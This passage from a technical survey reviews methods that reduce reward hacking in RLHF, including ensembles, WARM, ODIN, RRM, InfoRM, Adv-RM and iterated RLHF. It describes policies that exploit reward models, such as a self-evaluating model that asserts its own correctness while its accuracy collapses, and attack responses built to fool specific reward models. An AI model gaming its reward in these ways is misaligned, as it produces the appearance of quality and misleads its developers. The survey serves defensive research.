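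Averaging the weights of several reward models suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging their scores does. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a simplified network in which one layer detects features of a response and the next decides how much each feature counts. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. If many runs are averaged by score, the feature counts for p times its full value. If they are averaged by weight, the detector and its importance are each multiplied by p, so the feature counts for p² times its full value. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps 0.81 of its value under weight averaging, compared with 0.9 under score averaging. A feature that only 20% learn keeps 0.04, compared with 0.2.

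Weight averaging thus suppresses quirks that few runs learn, such as those a model picks up by memorising mislabelled examples. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. If every run learns a bias, p and p² both equal 1, so both methods keep the bias in full.

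In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so this result concerns only estimation error. Averaging the weights of six models gave a higher peak than averaging two. Averaging ten delayed the later fall but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. WARM with two models also beat averaging the scores of two models. The researchers didn't test score averaging with more models because of the computing resources it requires, so we don't know how the two methods would compare with six models each.

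Another way to save computation is to let the members share most of their network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three separate scoring layers to one language model and took the minimum of their scores. The gold reward was similar to that of an ensemble of three complete models. But members that use the same internal features are even less likely to make different mistakes, and a gold-judge experiment on one dataset might not reveal this.

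Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested several of these methods using human comparisons. Their own method copies parts of a model into eight specialised components, trains them together, and merges them back into one model by weighted averaging. Under PPO, its better versions generally earned more gold reward than WARM or four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, though gold reward still fell after its peak. The four-member ensemble took about four times as long as a single model to score responses, while the merged model took no longer.

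In their experiments, the mean did better than the minimum or the variance penalty when each ensemble's policy was compared with the policy from their best merged model. With GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. It won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the minimum, and won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues had also found the mean at or near the top in most settings, with pessimistic rules slightly ahead only for smaller reward models on one task. Pessimism strongly outperformed the mean in experiments with randomly flipped labels, but the evidence for preferring it is weaker in human comparisons.

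### The argument for ensembles

The theoretical case for averaging rests on three premises.

1. If a proxy reward is close to the true reward, a policy trained on the proxy earns nearly as much true reward as one trained on the true reward itself.
2. As an ensemble grows, its mean score approaches the average score that reward models of that kind would give.
3. That average score is the true reward.

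A large enough ensemble therefore trains a policy almost as well as the true reward would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for members that are independent draws from the same training process and are right on average. The expected shortfall in true reward then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is now the number of members. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty.

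The premise that a close proxy is good enough depends heavily on the KL penalty. For two reward functions r and s, the paper proves that

difference in true reward ≤ C · (standard deviation of true reward) · (root-mean-square difference between r and s).

Both bracketed quantities are computed over responses from the starting policy, so a response that this policy almost never writes has little effect on them, even if the proxy badly overrates it. Training can make such a response common, so the constant C has to be large enough to cover that case. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 and the penalty strength β is 1, C could be as large as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a weak penalty, the theorem gives the rate of improvement but no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five.

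The premise about averaging is easier to satisfy than it looks, because reward models trained on the same data from the same base model count as independent in the theorem's sense as long as their random seeds are independent. The average towards which the ensemble converges includes any errors the models share. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that this average is right.

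Suppose every member overrates a certain response by a shared amount b, and each also has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The typical error of the mean of n members is

√(b² + σ²/n).

With σ = 1 and no shared error, the typical error falls from 1 for one member to 0.45 for five and 0.20 for 25. With a shared error of 0.5, it falls from 1.12 to 0.67 and 0.54, and adding more members can never bring it below 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise conclude from their theorem that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that the biased reward would produce.

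Developers can make some shared errors independent by building the ensemble from separate pretraining runs. This works for errors that come from a particular base model, which explains why it helped in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Errors in the raters' judgements remain, so an ensemble reduces only the part of estimation error that varies between its members and does not reduce specification error.

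Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried evaluators that differed far more than models trained from different random seeds do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

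The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the model itself and one fixed model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The policy had learned to produce reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong. GSM8K has known answers, so measuring this fall in accuracy did not require a gold judge.

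Averaging logarithms gives an evaluator that assigns a low probability more influence than averaging probabilities would. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.745, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. This extra influence did not prevent the collapse. The researchers did not test the minimum, which might have done better if one evaluator had consistently given low scores. The policy was also one of its own evaluators, so a quarter of the reward came from a model that changed during training.

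Showing the evaluator the correct answer worked much better than adding evaluators. In another self-evaluation run, the researchers included the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, and accuracy declined only slightly over the long run. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. The true answers supplied information that no evaluator had, which adding more evaluators with a shared weakness had not done.

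### Pessimism with a single reward model

A reward can also be pessimistic without an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise responses that look unfamiliar. This could in principle catch a strange response that an ensemble would miss because all its members overrate it.

Their method, called *caution*, uses one reward model and a small second network. The second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using typical responses from the starting policy as training data. Its predictions are good for responses like those and poor for unusual ones, so the size of its error serves as a measure of novelty. In best-of-n sampling, the system then picks the response with the highest value of

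reward − λ · prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the second network requires prompts but no human judgements.

Yu and colleagues trained the second network on GSM8K responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then applied the method to GSM8K and two harder problem sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak, final | MATH-500: peak, final | BIG-Bench Hard: peak, final |
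|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination raised the peak and nearly eliminated the fall. On the harder problems, the reward model did harm, and picking the most typical response without it gave better results than combining it with the penalty. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer was long-winded, but it also lacked the required format, which typical responses had.

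The choice of novelty measure affects accuracy. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's own representation, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a randomly initialised network, an approach common in other areas of reinforcement learning. A more powerful second network also did slightly worse, because it learned to predict unusual responses too.

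A novelty penalty has different weaknesses from an ensemble. It lowers the score of any unusual response, including an unusually good one, and does little to prevent a hack that is already typical. If the starting policy often pads its answers, for example, padding will look familiar and receive little penalty. Yu and colleagues tested caution only in best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to write responses that look familiar to the second network but still exploit the reward model.

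## Reward models trained to ignore irrelevant features

An ensemble keeps any bias that all its members learn, such as a preference for long answers. Other methods try to remove such biases by training the reward model to ignore *spurious features*. These are properties of a response that predict raters' choices in the training data but do not make the response better. The usual examples are length, formatting such as lists and bold type, and flattery of the user.

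The aim is *invariance*. If responses y and y′ to a prompt x differ only in a spurious feature, the reward model should give them the same score:

r(x, y) = r(x, y′).

A policy then gains nothing by changing that feature alone. The hard part is deciding which features are spurious.

### When is length irrelevant?

Length can predict raters' choices either because raters like long answers for their own sake or because they like complete answers, which tend to be long. Removing a reward model's length bonus reduces estimation error if raters care about completeness, but if they like length itself, it overrides a preference the model had estimated correctly. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary comparison data cannot always distinguish these cases, for example when a feature rises and falls exactly in step with quality.

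Length is irrelevant only when everything else the reader cares about stays the same, which is hard to achieve in text because extra words usually change the content. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model to paraphrase answers without changing their quality, but warn that this can change quality by accident.

Some methods therefore only remove the correlation between score and length, which is different from making the score invariant to length. Suppose half of all answers are complete, and complete answers deserve one point more than incomplete answers. Complete answers are also 100 words longer on average, and lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 50 words. An invariant reward model would give the point for completeness and ignore length, but its scores would still correlate with length. To remove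 the correlation, a reward model could subtract 0.005 points per word. Complete answers would then lead by only half a point on average, and every extra 100 words would lower the score by half a point, whether or not the reader needed them.

### ODIN: a separate output for length

In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the designers name the feature to ignore. The reward model has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, which separate final layers compute from the same internal features. Training combines three losses:

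1. The ordinary comparison loss, with the sum r_Q + r_L in place of the single score.
2. A length loss, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length). It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
3. An orthogonality loss, |w_Q · w_L|, which pushes the weights of the two final layers towards right angles so that the outputs rely on different features.

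The developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone. If a long answer leads a short one by 2 points, and 1.5 of them come from the length output, its lead in the training reward is only 0.5. A later section covers reward models that combine several attribute scores instead of discarding one.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between its scores and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

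The bias did not disappear, however. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the 66% of test pairs where raters preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that the quality score still favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the raters. This is probably because the length loss measures correlation across a batch of responses to mostly different prompts. The model can reduce that correlation by giving lower scores to all responses on prompts that call for long answers, while still favouring the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The comparison loss does not discourage this, because it depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

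The researchers also trained policies against the repaired model, using PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies with the same average length. Above 210 tokens, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, although the researchers searched more settings for the ordinary runs, including reward caps and length penalties. Eight students who rated answers from policies of matched length also preferred ODIN. Matching lengths is a good control for the judge's bias, but the comparison uses selected checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether true reward would eventually have fallen.

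### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

The robust reward model (RRM) method treats a feature as spurious if the feature's effect on preference does not depend on the prompt, so designers do not have to list the features to ignore. It changes only the training data.

Take a comparison with prompt x, and draw two other comparisons at random from the dataset. This gives two responses written for x and four written for other prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, all of which the reward model can judge as answers to x:

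- One pair is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
- Eight pairs contain one response written for x and one written for another prompt. The response written for x wins, even if raters had rejected it in the original comparison.
- Six pairs contain only responses written for other prompts. Their label is a tie, so the model should give each response a probability of 0.5.

In the original data, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs, so a model could reach about 60% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the longer response wins only about half the time, because winners and losers come from the same pool. Over all nine pairs with a winner, this rule is about 51% accurate. In the six ties, any preference for length increases the loss.

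Most of the added pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and tested it on a random half of them. They kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on the difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that features that don't depend on the prompt matter less in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer anyway.

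They also used the reward models to select answers by best-of-n sampling and to label pairs for direct preference optimisation. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

| Reward model | Policy | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average characters |
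|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 57.6 | 40.5 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 41.1 | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 37.1 | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 43.3 | 52.5 | 1,723 |

With DPO, RRM improved the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the ordinary win rate by only 2. ODIN did worse than the ordinary reward model on one of these measures and much better on the other. These methods were supposed to settle whether the judge's preference for longer answers is an error, but how much they improve a policy depends on the answer to that question.

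Neither test used reinforcement learning, which could have kept exposing new weaknesses as the policy changed. Bukharin and colleagues, whose adversarial training the next section describes, also found RRM's added pairs effective.

Liu and colleagues prove that the added pairs remove the influence of spurious features, but the proof assumes that these features act the same way whatever the prompt. A neural network can learn a more complicated rule that gives all off-topic responses the same low score and favours the longer of two on-topic ones. This rule fits every added pair but keeps the original bias. The much shorter answers in the table suggest that the network mostly did not learn it. Flattery is harder to address because agreement with the user's opinion depends on what the user wrote, so RRM's definition treats it as part of quality.

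Srivastava and colleagues let a language model decide what matters. Their method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities a good answer to each question should have, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, which gives the reward model clear examples of what to reward. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss is

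−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss for a tie is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. Ties are useful because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer often changes its length too, and neither change should matter when the answer is off topic.

A 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench when trained with Crome, 82.5% with RRM and 81.2% with ordinary training. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45.5% of cases and RRM's better in 22.0%. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy against the Crome reward model.

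### InfoRM: compressing the representation

InfoRM leaves the decision to the raters' choices. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train the reward model to discard whatever does not help it predict those choices. Let X be the responses in a comparison, Y the rater's choice, and S the internal representation from which the model computes its scores. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − γ · I(X; S | Y).

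Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. The first term rewards information about the rater's choice, while the second penalises any further detail about the responses, with γ setting the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this an *information bottleneck*.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so the method optimises a bound. For each response, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for every coordinate of S. It then draws a random value for each coordinate and computes the score from those values. The loss is the ordinary comparison loss plus γ times a cost for each coordinate:

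½ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

This is the KL divergence between the coordinate's distribution and a standard normal one. A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 carries a clear signal and adds a penalty of 2.3. The network keeps a feature only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

The bottleneck discourages the network from memorising the details of mislabelled examples, but it does not push the network to discard length when raters favour long answers. Length then helps predict their choices, and the network can encode it as a single number, which takes up little capacity. The bottleneck therefore mainly addresses estimation error.

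The researchers trained policies with PPO in two sets of experiments. The first used a gold judge with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.4 billion. With an ordinary proxy, gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward rose, especially after the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising throughout training. An ordinary proxy did better with a KL penalty than without one, but still did worse than InfoRM at every penalty strength they tried.

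The second set used human comparisons as training data, and GPT-4 judged the results. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, InfoRM's policy beat one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty 49.0% of the time and lost 19.5%. Against WARM, the weight-averaging method, it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%. On prompts from a different dataset, it was about level with WARM, winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%. Combining the two methods beat WARM alone on all four test sets, which suggests that they correct partly different errors.

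The compressed representation may also help to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of common signs of overoptimisation, such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition, and had it mark the responses that showed them. Most of these lay far from the starting policy's responses in the compressed space. They turned this into a warning signal by grouping the trained policy's responses into clusters and measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the signal jumped between steps 600 and 700. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found the same separation using a distance that accounts for the spread of the starting policy's responses. GPT-4 was not asked to look for well-written padding, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether the signal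 would catch it.

### Newer methods

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) targets extreme scores instead of particular features. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its internal representation of a response by a fixed set of weights. The researchers found that ordinary training makes the sizes of these representations vary excessively, which can produce extreme scores on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. An outlying score then increases the loss unless other scores cancel it. Eisenstein and colleagues had applied a similar penalty to each pair of responses, but their aim was to give the reward models in an ensemble a common zero point.

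The method improved accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a harder reward model benchmark. Hong and colleagues also used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's answers were 40% shorter and its win rate was 7% higher. The method does not specifically train the reward model to ignore length, so at least some of the extra length that policies usually learn may come from extreme scores rather than the raters' preferences.

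Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many features:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a feature is present in this response, and each Φ measures how much the feature counts in general. None can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers expect this to favour features that predict preferences consistently rather than only by accident.

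They tested the method on RM-Bench's hard subset, whose designers made the wrong answers longer and better formatted than the right ones. The correlation between score and length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. The reward model could still have a bias that predicts preferences throughout the data, since the method does not identify length as irrelevant.

Duan and colleagues then used PPO to train two policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but averaging their results for the individual benchmarks gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. In a small human evaluation, two experts preferred one of the trained policies in 51% of comparisons and its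 starting model in 31%. A comparison with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model would have been better evidence that the method reduces hacking.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repairs a finished reward model without retraining it. The researchers first built a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. Eight reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but each had weaknesses. One with 3 billion parameters did so in only 21.4% of pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

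To make the repair, the researchers pick the three or four kinds of professional flaw that a reward model handles worst. For each kind, they take the training pairs on which the model prefers the flawed response, and average the difference between its internal representations of the flawed and good responses. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. If w is the vector of weights that turns a representation into a score, the edit for a single direction is

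w_new = w − α (w · v) v.

Moving a response one unit along v changes its score by w · v before the edit and by (1 − α)(w · v) after it. With α = 1, the score is invariant to that direction. The researchers chose α separately for each model using held-out pairs, and every value was above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. The edited models therefore penalise the directions they used to reward, and at α = 2.5 the penalty is 1.5 times as large as the original reward.

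On the targeted flaws, the eight models' average share of correct choices rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on the same examples helped less for every model. On the other flaws, three of the eight models became worse by up to 1.9 points. For one model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat questions rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

The researchers did not train a policy against any of the edited models. The edit changes only three or four directions in a representation with many more, so a policy might still learn to exploit others.

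### Correcting for length does not cure overoptimisation

An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues gives reason to doubt that removing one spurious feature is enough. In their study of direct preference optimisation on Reddit summaries, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without a correction that discourages long summaries.

The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but the win rate against human-written summaries still rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that the correction may have made overoptimisation worse. The corrected model did better when they adjusted the win rate for length, but it did worse than the uncorrected model when both stayed close to the starting policy.

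In direct preference optimisation, log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] is an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained more in smaller models and when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They hypothesise that a model relies on simple features first when it has little capacity or can't move far from its starting point. If so, a length correction would matter most early on, and a policy that moved further could still exploit features it doesn't correct for.

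This was a penalty on the length of the policy's responses rather than a change to the reward model, so it doesn't directly test ODIN or RRM. In the ODIN experiments, a similar penalty during reinforcement learning improved policies less than ODIN did. But even if a reward model ignored length perfectly, a policy could still exploit the model's other errors.

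## Reward models trained on the responses that fool them

*Adversarial training* starts with a search for responses that the reward model overrates. Developers add these responses to the training data as the rejected half of new comparisons, then retrain the reward model. The methods in the previous section start from some idea of what a reward model should ignore, but this search can find weaknesses that nobody would have anticipated.

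Both good and bad responses can score highly, so each method needs evidence beyond the score to identify the responses that deserve a low one. The source of that evidence largely determines which errors the method can correct.

### Adv-RM: attacking one reward model with the help of another

Bukharin and colleagues take the evidence from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy, which learns to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores low. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T(x) be the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to prompt x. When R₁(x, y) is above T(x), the attack policy's reward is

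R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y).

Otherwise its reward is R₁ minus a penalty large enough to make failing the threshold always worse than passing it.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 1, a response with scores of 5 and 2 gets the same reward as one with scores of 1 and −2, even though both models rate the first response favourably. With λ = 10, the first gets −15 and the second gets 21. In one experiment, weighting the scores equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%. Removing the threshold cut it to zero, because the attack policy can then get a high reward by writing text that both models rate poorly.

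Bukharin and colleagues keep only the responses that pass the threshold and produce an unusually large gap between the two models. They pair each one with an ordinary response from the starting policy and label the ordinary response as better, so the new comparisons need no human judgement. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

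Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analyse a similar alternation as a game between a learned model and a policy that exploits its errors. They argue that the theory extends to reward hacking, but their experiments cover only control tasks.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on three leading reward models of the time. Four annotators compared the attack's responses with ordinary ones, judging 50 pairs for each method. The attack succeeded if the reward model scored its response higher but the annotators preferred the ordinary one. This happened in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter one. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in at most 20%.

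Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model favoured long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model favoured text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed against the others, so a list of one model's flaws would have been of little use for the rest.

### What disagreement between reward models shows

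Like pessimistic ensembles, Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models, but it uses that disagreement to find training examples rather than to lower rewards. To test how well disagreement tracks quality, Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models, trained with different random seeds, with the rewards given by a gold judge. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from the attack policy.

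Similar reward models give ordinary responses slightly different scores, and these differences are mostly noise. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise to the reward for most of what a policy writes early in training. Large differences are more informative, because at least one of the models must be badly wrong.

However, the correlation of −0.70 partly reflects how the attack works. The attack policy keeps R₁ high and pushes R₂ down, so among its responses a larger gap mostly means a lower score from the second model. The correlation shows that the second model gives low scores to bad responses of the kind this search finds, but disagreement may be less informative about other unusual responses.

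Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a bad response that both models overrate. If both have learned to reward padding, a padded answer gets a high R₂, which steers the attack policy strongly away from writing it. When the second model underrates an unusual but good response, Adv-RM wrongly labels that response as worse than an ordinary one. The method therefore mainly corrects estimation errors that the two models do not share.

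### Longer training, but only slightly better policies

Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models. With human comparisons as training data and language models as judges, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a gold-judge experiment, true reward peaked only slightly higher with Adv-RM but fell much less afterwards. Adv-RM therefore helps mainly by limiting the damage from training too long.

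Ordinary training took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 224 hours to train an attack policy and another reward model, so two rounds triple the total to 672 hours.

The repair raised the reward model's RewardBench score only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer choosing between the two models by that benchmark would have seen almost no reason to pay three times as much for the repaired one.

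### Protection against other attacks

A policy in training may find failures that the attack policy missed. Adv-RM's attack policy starts as an ordinary language model and writes mostly readable text. Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish by passing a language model's output through a fixed scrambling of its tokens, which produced text that Adv-RM would be unlikely to generate.

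In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how far protection against one attack carries over to others. Each attack edited a rejected response up to 512 times to try to make it outscore the preferred one. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, or plausible word swaps proposed by a language model. During training, the researchers penalised a 3-billion-parameter reward model whenever an edited response scored higher than the original. This penalty again needs no human labels, because random typos and swaps are very unlikely to improve an answer.

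The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Reward model trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against the others. Plausible word swaps still succeeded almost every time, although combined training raised the average number of edits they took from 49 to 83. All the success rates are high because the edit budget was large, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute values.

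Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policy trained with the combined method won 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model won 39.9%. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The policies trained with the combined method also stayed closer to their starting point. These comparisons don't show how true reward changed during training, so the ordinary policy may simply have gone further past its peak in true reward.

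*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to guide the search for its own failures, without training a separate attack policy. Adding about 5% of such examples to the training data made the reward model more robust to unfamiliar variations, though not necessarily robust to all of them.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Developers can also use the policy they are training to find responses that fool the reward model. In *iterated RLHF*, they train the policy, collect judgements of its latest responses, retrain the reward model on those judgements, and repeat. Anthropic's researchers used this method in 2022 because their reward model had too little data on high-scoring responses.

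Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter judge model in place of human raters. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds and collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the judge's score, called the gold reward, fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it still fell slightly but stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

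Retraining on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, partly because it used more data. The reward model in the fourth round was trained on four times as many comparisons as the one in the first. But retraining on only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant, also clearly improved on the first round. This suggests that judgements of the policy's current responses are more useful than the same number of judgements of its early ones.

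Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round of policy training began. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it kept behaviour learned under earlier, weaker reward models, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a weighted average of the latest policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

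In practice, people would have to supply the new labels. This makes iterated RLHF slow and expensive, but it gives the reward model information that the old data lacked. Raters who preferred slightly longer summaries in the first round might reject summaries twice as long in the next. If they still prefer the longer ones, the new comparisons will reinforce the same specification error in the reward model.

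### Reweighting the old comparisons

Developers can also try to keep the reward model current without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. If π₀ is the policy that wrote the responses and π is the current one, a comparison between A and B gets the weight

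[π(A | x) · π(B | x)] / [π₀(A | x) · π₀(B | x)].

Suppose the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write response A and half as likely to write response B. The comparison of A and B then gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With unlimited data, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's own responses, because a rater's judgement of two responses does not depend on which policy wrote them.

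With limited data, a few comparisons would get enormous weights and dominate training. The researchers therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001. This makes the correction very mild: a pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times more likely to write gets a weight of only about 1.11. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model and reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

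The policies summarised Reddit posts, and a gold judge with 8 billion parameters compared their summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 62.9% under standard PPO to 73.6%, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 80.5% to 89.6%.

Much of this gain came from the change to the KL penalty. In a single-seed comparison, standard PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method, which also used the reweighted reward model, reached 71.7%. Some of the last 4 points or so may come from switching to a newly trained reward model with different errors, rather than from the reweighting, because the comparison did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO also helped, but less than the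 full method.

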